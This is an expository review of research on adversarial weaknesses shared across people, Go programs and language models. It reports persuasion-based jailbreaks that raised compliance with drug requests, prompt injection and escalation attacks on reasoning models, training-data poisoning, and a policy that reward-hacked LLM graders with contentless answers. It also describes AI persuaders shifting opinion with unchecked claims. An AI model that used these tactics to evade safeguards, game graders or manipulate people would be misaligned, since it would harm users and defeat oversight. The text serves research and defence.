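In the first game, people repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw whether it gave a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. It mostly put the target square's rewards on turns when the person was likely to pick that square, and the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to pick it. Some players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and return to the target. For these players, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

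It is debatable whether these people made a mistake. Suppose the target square has given a reward in 10 of 30 tries and the other square in none of 10. Anyone who assumes that each square has fixed odds should prefer the target, even after careful thought. The attack relied at least partly on people's reasonable but false assumption that nobody was rearranging the rewards.

The second game depends more on lapses of attention. People had to press a key for a common shape, which appeared on 90% of 350 turns, and do nothing for a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it placed more of them towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. It received no information about the individual player, which makes this game the closest to a universal attack. The attack was weak, adding only about two errors per person.

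In the third game, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some to a partner. The amount sent was tripled, and the partner could return any portion of it. The adversary played the partner. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and repaid nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues also used the same method with a different goal and tested the resulting partner on another 155 people. It made the two players' earnings more equal than a random partner did.

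They also tested whether attacks transfer between the network fitted to people and Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates each option's value and updates the estimate after every reward. An adversary trained against Q-learning got it to choose the target square 73.4% of the time, while the adversary built for people managed only 55.2%. The network fitted to people chose the target 76.4% of the time against its own adversary and 58.1% against the one built for Q-learning. Measured as the increase over 50%, the transferred attacks kept between a fifth and a third of their effect. Both learners played the same game for the same rewards, so this is evidence that the task alone doesn't produce the same weaknesses in every learner.

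George, Iyer and colleagues later tried to explain the steering in *Attractor Inversion*. They replaced the first network with one of four units, small enough to analyse directly, and proposed a way to audit reward schedules for covert manipulation.

### Classic persuasion tactics on language models

The psychologist Robert Cialdini grouped many of the tactics that salespeople and fraudsters use under seven principles. People tend to defer to experts, act consistently with earlier commitments, help those they like, return favours, want what is scarce, follow the crowd and favour members of their own group.

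A Wharton team that included Cialdini tested whether the principles work on language models. For each principle, they wrote prompts that used it and similar control prompts that left it out. The first version, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), reports 28,000 conversations in which GPT-4o mini was asked either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. The model complied 33.3% of the time without a persuasion principle and 72.0% with one.

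The team now calls that study preliminary. The version published in May 2026, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), covers three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations about six regulated substances, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table compares the 2026 results with those for the 2025 drug request.

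| Principle | 2026, without | 2026, with | 2025, without | 2025, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

In 2026, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, across models from three companies, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. Some effects were much larger than the average. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance with one request rose from 6% to 66% when the request appeared to come from a relative instead of a stranger.

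The control columns, which use no persuasion principle, are a reason for caution. In 2025, GPT-4o mini complied with the same drug request anywhere from 0.7% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the control wording around it. In 2026 the control rates still ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread more than twice as large as the average effect of persuasion. Incidental details of a prompt can matter as much as a persuasion principle, so the study is better evidence that the models are easy to sway than that they are swayed in specifically human ways. The researchers also warn against ranking the principles, since each result depends on how they worded the principle.

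Meincke and colleagues also chose atypical requests, about substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which leaves the most room for persuasion to work. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, the rates include partial answers.

### A human tactic that backfires on some models

The door-in-the-face technique, which is not one of the seven principles, gave much less consistent results on newer models. The persuader makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for something smaller. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50.0% of people agreed to the small request after refusing the large one, compared with 16.7% of those who heard only the small one. Later meta-analyses found a reliable but much smaller effect, with correlations of about 0.07 to 0.15. If about half of people agree overall, that means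 a difference of 7 to 15 percentage points.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested the technique on nine models. The 60 small requests each asked for an unflattering opinion about a real institution. The large request asked the model to rank all such institutions, call the ranking objectively correct, and insult anyone who disagreed.

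| Model | Complied when asked directly | Complied after refusing the large request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% |

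The technique worked on four Claude models and backfired on Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to be significant. So it did not work on any of the three models that were susceptible to the seven principles.

In every model, refusing a large request on an unrelated topic raised compliance less, or lowered it more, than refusing a related one, so asking for less helped to some extent. The models differed in how they behaved after refusing something. The gains were also narrow. When Jordan used requests that the models had refused on public benchmarks, which mostly asked for something usable such as instructions or code, no model complied significantly more often, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often.

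The failures don't prove that the models are unlike people, because the technique also backfires on people when the first request is excessive or illegitimate. A demand to insult everyone who disagrees may well count as excessive. The comparison is awkward because either a rise or a fall in the models' compliance would match something seen in people.

### Did the models learn our weaknesses or imitate our replies?

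Models might respond to persuasion because training on human text gave them something like human susceptibility, so that an expert's name makes them more willing to help. Or they might only be imitating the text. Agreement often follows a mention of an expert in books and conversations, and a model that predicts text will reproduce that pattern. Meincke and colleagues rely on the second mechanism in their predictions for each persuasion principle, although they call the models "parahuman", meaning that the models act as if they had human motives. They add that human raters then reward polite and cooperative answers, which could make the models more susceptible.

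One observation supports imitation. Two of the Wharton researchers told Dolan that a model was more likely to do something if they said a survey of people favoured it, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. Human writing is full of people following other people and contains very little about AIs following other AIs. A model with a general urge to follow its peers might have responded to the survey of AIs too, but the observation isn't decisive, because the model may have learned to treat people as its peers.

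Newer models comply much less when they notice a tactic, according to the researchers, who had to hide the time pressure in a long list of dull details. People also resent obvious manipulation and write about resenting it, so we would expect this under either reading.

Imitation alone does not easily explain the size of the effects, because a model that faithfully imitated people should be misled about as often as they are. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a comparison in which researchers adapted a game for people into text. Players looked for the most valuable basket of hidden prizes, giving up points to reveal each prize, while the game made one option the default, suggested it or highlighted it. The models were far more easily misled than people.

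Human text alone can't explain Jordan's results either. Developers train their models on much of the same web text, yet the same tactic more than doubled compliance on Claude Opus 5 and nearly eliminated it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Post-training probably accounts for much of that difference.

Some of these tactics may also work because the cues they use are normally useful. Experts tend to have legitimate reasons for their questions, and what most people do is some evidence of what is acceptable. But anyone can falsely claim to be an expert. Such a claim may resemble a non-robust feature in an image, because both are normally useful but easy to fake. A mind that had never read human text might also rely on such cues if it had to judge strangers' requests without being able to check who they were.

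If language models give way to the same persuasion tactics as people because they inherited human susceptibility or imitate human replies, the overlap is no reason to expect the same weakness in a mind with a different origin. If they give way because the cues are useful to anyone who has to judge requests, the weakness could be much more general. The Wharton study can't separate these possibilities because every model in it learned from human text.

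### Does one message move most people?

A universal attack on people would be a single message that changes most people's minds. The largest experiments on AI persuasion have found messages that reliably shift average opinion, but nothing that comes close to a universal attack.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position, and those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among initial opponents.

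The closest equivalent to a fixed attack was a 200-word message with no conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues report in the journal version of the study that these messages moved people 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote them and 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversations with the same models moved people about 3 points more.

An average shift of 6 points could mean that everyone moved 6 points, or that one person in ten moved 60 and the rest did not move. The effect of personalisation offers a clue, because giving the models information about a person's views, and sometimes their age, gender and politics, added only 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5. If different people had needed very different arguments, one might have expected personalisation to help more.

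The amount of information mattered much more. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values produced a smaller shift than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion.

Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 study, 81% of claims were rated accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that compared AI with human experts, found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

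Making many claims could plausibly exploit a weakness that many people share, because a reader who can't check claims as fast as they arrive may treat their number as a sign of a strong case. But the researchers point out that more claims could also work by giving each person a better chance of meeting an argument they find convincing, which would not be a weakness if the argument is sound. They can't distinguish these two explanations with their data.

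### Expert persuaders, and how long the effects last

The 2026 study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On political issues, ordinary people shifted opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. Coaching raised the debaters' effect to 9.7 points, but the improvement was not significant. The AI systems averaged 13.9 points in the two main experiments. No human persuader had an estimated effect above 9.9.

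When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's message length and writing speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits, compared with about 37 without them. Its advantage therefore probably came from the number of claims it made rather than from an argument humans had failed to find.

The AI was significantly more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups the researchers examined. Its advantage was 8.7 points among people who started out less favourable to the position and 3.7 points among those who started out more favourable. The advantage was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue.

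Other experiments show how much the effect depends on the setting:

- Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, describe a study in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters only 3.9 points towards her.
- On a yes-or-no measure of opinion, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average effect of about 20 percentage points for AI and 13.5 for human persuasion.
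- *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour too. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that shifts in attitude and in behaviour can be unrelated, and that dense information is less effective at getting people to act.

In one fundraising experiment, an AI described to people what a donation would achieve. People could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

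Most of the effects faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations also disappeared after about four and a half months. People may have forgotten the arguments, so the fading doesn't show that they recognized flaws in them on reflection.

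### Comparing people with machines

The closest equivalent to an attack success rate here is the share of opponents who changed sides, not the 9.4-point shift on an opinion scale. In the 2026 study, 48% of people who had opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various human persuaders. Some people would have switched even after a neutral conversation, because answers vary from one occasion to the next. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 16.5 points, so its own effect was probably at least that large.

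Attacks on machines often work much better than attacks on people. Universal patterns changed more than three quarters of the labels given by the image classifiers they were built for. Jordan cites earlier studies in which gradually escalating from harmless to harmful requests worked on language models 84% to 94% of the time. But the gap is sometimes narrow. The seven persuasion principles raised the 2026 models' compliance by 16 points, about the same as the AI's lead among opponents. A well-trained model can also resist nearly all of a fixed set of attacks.

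Attackers of machines also have a large advantage because they can try thousands of variations on identical copies of a model that doesn't remember earlier attempts, which is impossible with a person. Dezfouli and colleagues worked around this by attacking a network fitted to people's choices. The 2025 persuasion study used a similar method, training a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind, then having it pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models and 0.6 points to that of commercial ones.

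Those gains are small, but they come from choosing among a dozen fluent replies, which is a much narrower search than the automated ones that produce jailbreak suffixes. A search guided by a much better model of human reactions might find stronger messages, including persuasive but wrong arguments. So far, the evidence shows that a persuader can use tendencies people share to shift average opinion, and that most of the shift is temporary.

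## One weakness shared by superhuman Go programs

People who give in to a persuader may know too little to judge the case. That explanation doesn't fit the best Go programs, which play far better than any person yet lose to an opponent that a beginner can beat.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty.

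### How KataGo learns and searches

KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. Before it moves, KataGo searches ahead, using the network to pick promising lines of play and evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, each of which adds roughly one new position.

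KataGo learns by playing against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves that the search preferred. The improved network then plays the next batch.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo is superhuman with about 128 visits per move. By their estimated ratings, the best human player would win about one game in 40 against KataGo with 512 visits.

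### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

The researchers trained another program, the adversary, to beat a copy of KataGo whose weights never changed. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights. It learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random weights, so it trained first against earlier versions of KataGo, then against the latest version, which was given more and more search.

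The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the adversary. This only worked when KataGo searched very little, and a hand-written rule about passing stopped it completely. The researchers then trained against KataGo with this rule added and produced a much stronger attack, which used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training. The table shows how the second adversary did against the original KataGo.

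| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so searching more is not a practical defence.

Wang and colleagues also tested KataGo against simple scripted opponents, the equivalent of testing a classifier with random noise. One played random moves, another played along the edge of the board, and a third mirrored KataGo's moves. None did well once KataGo used even four visits, so KataGo is not fragile against strange play in general.

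### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The adversary wins with a cyclic attack. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with a large ring. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring and captures all of it at once. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

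David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, that information would return to where it started, and the network would count the same liberties again. If a ring had 6 liberties and the count went round three times, the ring would seem to have 18 and look very safe. In a comment on *There Are (Probably) No Superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack, Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Training would therefore almost never penalize this way of counting.

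An ordinary amateur can see that the stones form a loop and count each liberty once. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring at any point before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found. The simplest defence is to capture the small group inside the ring first.

The adversary is also a weak player, since it gives up much of the board to set its trap. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. On a public server, it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about novice level. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team had beaten later adversaries fairly easily too.

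A player can resist the attack without understanding it, though. Attacks that worked on the latest KataGo transferred poorly to a much earlier version. The team's expert thought this version survived an early form of the attack because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do. People with a little more experience defend better because they can see which group is in danger.

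### Transfer to other programs, and to a human attacker

Wang and colleagues tried the adversary, unchanged, on two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary plays like a novice. It still predicted its opponent's replies using KataGo's network, which put it at a disadvantage.

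People were much better at transferring the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest available on a public server and had no connection to the team. He also won after giving the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones. With nine extra stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. Pelrine beat Leela Zero running at 100,000 visits per move too.

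Other players then used the ring to beat more programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs the attack works on.

The adversary's few wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo therefore understate the weakness that these programs share with KataGo. A fixed attack depends on details of timing and position that work against its source model, while a person who understands the idea can adapt it to each opponent. Jailbreak tests are also affected by whether the tester copies an attack or reuses its trick. The difference is easier to see in Go, because anyone can check whether the program lost a ring of stones.

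### Repairs, and new attacks on the repaired programs

Wu began repairing KataGo in December 2022. He chose ring positions by hand and started about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from them, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary could beat KataGo only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing a ring.

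*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests by members of the same team on later versions of this repair and on a more thorough one of their own. For their own repair, they trained KataGo in nine rounds. In each round the program learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the improved program. The table shows the win rates of new ring attacks, each trained after the repair.

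| Repaired program | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with much more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) |

The researchers spent different amounts of computing on each attack, so the rising figures don't show that KataGo was getting weaker. The repairs helped, since all four rates are below the original 97.3%. They also increased the computing needed to find a successful attack. In the nine-round experiment, the attacking side used about 18 times as much computing as the defending side.

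After each round of repairs, the program won nearly all its games against earlier adversaries if it searched a little. But the next adversary would change the size of the ring, its place on the board or the shape of the group inside, and the program would often misjudge the position again. Tseng and colleagues say that these differences hardly matter to a person, who could almost certainly beat every version after learning to beat one.

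They also found a different kind of flaw. One adversary got the December 2023 version of KataGo to needlessly give away two stones, which brought a dead group back to life. It won 91% of games at 512 visits, but it never won against the original KataGo or a program with another type of network, even when those programs used only four visits. This flaw seems specific to one version of one program. By contrast, the final ring-attack adversary from the nine rounds won 36% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it had not trained against that version.

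### The network, the training or the game?

The programs in the first wave of defeats probably all used convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information only from nearby points. The network's design was an obvious possible cause of the weakness, since such a network has to combine many local views to recognize a large ring.

Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned only from its own games and reached the level of top professionals, winning two of three games against them. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, a level at which the researchers estimate the transformer is superhuman.

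In a small-board position with a ring, the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, although Black was winning. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

The transformer therefore has the same weakness as the convolutional networks, although the choice of network may still affect how severe it is. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, compared a convolutional network with a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers. The original adversary played each network from 24 positions in which a ring had already formed. The convolutional network lost 70.44% of these games and the hybrid lost 23.91%. But they did not train a new adversary against the hybrid, and KataGo's first repair also looked successful until someone trained a new adversary against it.

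Tseng and colleagues think that self-play is the most likely remaining cause. A program that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore unusual attacks, because neither side can exploit a ring. However, Ju and colleagues compared networks trained without self-play, on a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional network still lost most of its games. These networks were much weaker than the best KataGo, so they might have lost some games for other reasons. Still, the result suggests self-play is not necessary for the weakness.

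*Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, also raises the possibility that the weakness comes from the strategic dynamics of Go. The game alone can't explain it, because people play Go too and don't make the same mistake.

The clearest similarity among the vulnerable networks is that they learned from games in which large, endangered rings are extremely rare. Both self-play and human games would teach them a way of judging groups that works in almost all other positions. The models that Wallace and colleagues fooled with single words had also learned a shortcut that worked on their training data. Human players see few such rings too, but they know the rule for capturing stones and can apply it to a shape they have never seen.

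This account could apply to learners outside Go, since any learner might pick up a rule that fails only in rare cases, but it doesn't imply that they would all pick up the same rule. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo follow the same basic recipe as DeepMind's AlphaZero, and the closed programs probably do too, so their shared weakness is little evidence about minds that learn in another way.

### Searching longer with the same judgement

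KataGo's strength did not protect it. Tseng and colleagues found that as their transformer program and a small convolutional one trained for longer, both became better at Go and more vulnerable to the original adversary. Average skill depends on the positions that normally occur, while an adversary can keep steering the game towards the few that the program gets wrong. A program can therefore improve on average without becoming harder to exploit.

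Giving KataGo more time to search helped, up to a point. The team's expert picked ten lost games and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a wrong move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but it found a correct move in eight with 500,000. However, the adversary can set traps that take longer to close. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move. Given a billion visits for each position, it still chose a losing move every time.

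The search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, examining more positions will not correct the error until the search gets close enough to the capture for the loss to become obvious. This is a much narrower kind of deliberation than the written reasoning of newer language models, where a model can at least write out an assumption and check it.

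KataGo also could not learn from losing, because its weights stay fixed during play. After a hundred identical defeats, it would evaluate the next ring just as it did the first. A person who kept losing large groups this way would probably become suspicious of rings, even without knowing exactly what was wrong. People had to notice KataGo's pattern of losses, and Wu had to choose positions to train it on.

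The Go results are therefore good evidence that a whole family of highly skilled minds can share a weakness, but weak evidence about reflective reasoners. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that would update the program while an adversary is still learning to beat it. Such a program could at least change its judgement after a defeat, but judging by the nine rounds, it might learn to avoid one kind of ring and then lose to the next.

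## Do language models that reason at length still share weaknesses?

Language models that write out their reasoning before they answer are the closest to a reflective reasoner of the machines that researchers have attacked. Longer thinking protects them well against some attacks but hardly at all against others.

### How a reasoning model works

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that a reasoning model first produces a chain of reasoning, one token at a time, and then an answer that depends on both the original input and the chain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually hide the chain from users.

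The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answer. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to catch a mistake, but it adds no knowledge, and a false belief in the weights can also affect the reasoning that should correct it.

Researchers can change how long a model reasons without retraining it, so they can test the effect of length on its own. Wu and colleagues cut off the reasoning when it reached a set length. If the model began to stop earlier, they added a word that prompted it to continue.

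### Attacks that fade as the model thinks longer

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In many of their tests, the model received an arithmetic problem and a marked block of text that it was instructed to ignore. The attacker controlled the block and tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

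One attack filled the block with examples of a model giving the attacker's answer. For any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model thought longer. It sometimes rose first, apparently because the model needed a little thinking to work out what the attacker wanted. The pattern was similar for instructions hidden in web pages, with the success rate reaching zero in most settings. The researchers had not trained the models to resist any of these attacks.

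But when an attacking program reworded requests for harmful information and learned from its failures, it usually succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how long the model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the rules than to the model. The rules leave some cases open, and more thinking can't settle them. Once the program had removed any sign of bad intent, a helpful answer might no longer break a rule, and even human judges often disagreed about such cases.

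Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Thinking level | Prompts from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
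| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The setting with the most reasoning took about twice as many attempts to break as the one with the least. But transfer stopped falling at level 3. The last three percentages represent about 17, 16 and 15 of the 80 prompts at each level, which is no real difference. The prompts that still worked may have used loopholes in the rules, or a weakness that this model doesn't detect however long it reasons. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

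### Where extra thinking fails or backfires

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion weights, varying the length of the reasoning chain from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The model QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest chains and 75% with the longest. It also became better at keeping a secret. Longer chains hardly changed how often it or the other models refused harmful requests.

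They attribute the improved resistance to planted instructions mainly to their own prompts, which explicitly told the models not to follow instructions in the data. OpenAI's arithmetic test included a similar warning. A person who knows that a letter contains a trick, and in which paragraph, can avoid it much more easily than someone with no reason to be suspicious. These experiments therefore show that thinking helps a model act on a warning, but not that it helps a model without one.

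The result reversed when Wu and colleagues looked for unwanted content in the reasoning itself. By this measure, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its chain grew. If every token has at least a small chance $p$ of being unwanted, a chain of $L$ tokens contains one with probability

$$P \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

With $p$ at one in 10,000, this probability is 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. The increase matters if an attacker can read the chain of thought, or if the model can use tools while it reasons. But a model that writes down a planted instruction to reject it has not been fooled, so the reversal is weak evidence about the model's final judgement.

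Other work found failures in the answers as well:

- According to *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), long reasoning is associated with models abandoning answers that were correct.
- Fortune (2025) reported on an attack that hides harmful requests among reasoning steps, and which succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests on major commercial models.
- The attack in *Thought-Transfer* (2026) planted a flawed idea through the training data. Raising the thinking budget from 512 to 2,048 tokens reduced the attack's success by 12%, but at 4,096 tokens and above the flawed reasoning came back.

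*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a hypothesis that would explain much of this. Extra thinking should help most when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, and it should help more in models that are already fairly robust. The paper's experiments supported the second prediction. If the hypothesis is right, thinking mainly lets a model apply defences it has already learned, so extra thinking would help least against unfamiliar attacks.

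### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for unrelated sentences that would make a model fail at mathematics problems. Attacking a reasoning model directly is slow and expensive, so they developed the attacks on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that doesn't reason at length. An automated attacker added words to each problem and revised them up to 20 times. It succeeded on 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had originally solved, or 35%. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model from the same lineage, got 114 of the 574 altered problems wrong, a transfer rate of about 20%.

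The true rate is probably lower. The researchers checked R1's failures by hand and found that only 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning. R1 was wrong on about 80% of those, which leaves around 55 clear cases.

They then picked three sentences that seemed to work regardless of the problem and added them to 225 other problems. The sentences were general financial advice, trivia about an animal, and a question suggesting a possible answer. The table shows how much each sentence multiplied the usual error rate in R1 and in a Qwen model trained on R1's outputs.

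| Added sentence | R1 | Qwen model trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| General advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Trivia | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Suggested answer | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

The headline result comes from the bottom row, where R1's error rate rises from 1.5% to 4.5%. But that row counts a failure if any of three sentences worked, while the 1.5% appears to be the rate for a single attempt. A model that ignored the sentences and made independent random errors 1.5% of the time would get at least one of three attempts wrong 4.4% of the time. Real errors cluster on hard problems, so the fair baseline is below 4.4%, but the single-sentence rows are a safer guide. They show at most a doubling of a small error rate. The paper's abstract says the trivia more than doubles errors, which the figures for these two models don't support.

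The sentences had a clearer effect on response length. R1's response was more than 1.5 times as long as before on 28% of the altered problems, and more than twice as long on 16%. For OpenAI's o1 the figures were 26% and 10%. These figures aren't compared with how much the length varies between two runs of the same unaltered problem, so some of the increase may be ordinary variation.

The evidence that errors transfer comes only from related models, namely V3, R1 and the Qwen model trained on R1's outputs. For OpenAI's models, the study reports only response lengths. Rajeev and colleagues write that people ignore the added sentences when solving the problems, but they report no experiment with people.

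Distractions that look relevant do more damage. *DAGGER* (2026) added surplus information to mathematics problems, such as quantities belonging to someone the question didn't ask about. Ordinary models lost up to 40.7 percentage points of accuracy. Reasoning models lost 14.2 to 19.9 points and used about five times as many tokens. Reasoning helped a lot, but a careful schoolchild would probably have lost less accuracy. Irrelevant material can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models wrote significantly fewer reasoning tokens when a problem came with a long irrelevant text or in the middle of other tasks, and that prompting and further training did little to make them more robust.

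### Empty answers that graders accept

Developers use language models to grade other models' answers and use the grades as training rewards. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) found a shared weakness by accident when one of their training runs collapsed. The model in training had started giving very short answers that introduced a solution without containing one, and the grader kept marking them correct.

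They then tested ten such contentless answers, some only a punctuation mark, on graders from several companies. Each grader received a question from one of five collections, the correct answer and the contentless answer, and had to decide whether the two answers matched.

| Grader | Empty answers marked correct, on average | Highest rate for one answer on one collection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
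| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B after repair | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The graders were generally decent. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, was right 94% of the time on a standard test of ordinary answers. Their failure was quite specific and occurred in models from four companies, which makes it one of the better candidates for a shared exploit among language models. But the models were vulnerable on different kinds of problems. Claude 4 Sonnet was fooled most often on competition mathematics, where o1 was almost never fooled, and o1 did worst on school arithmetic.

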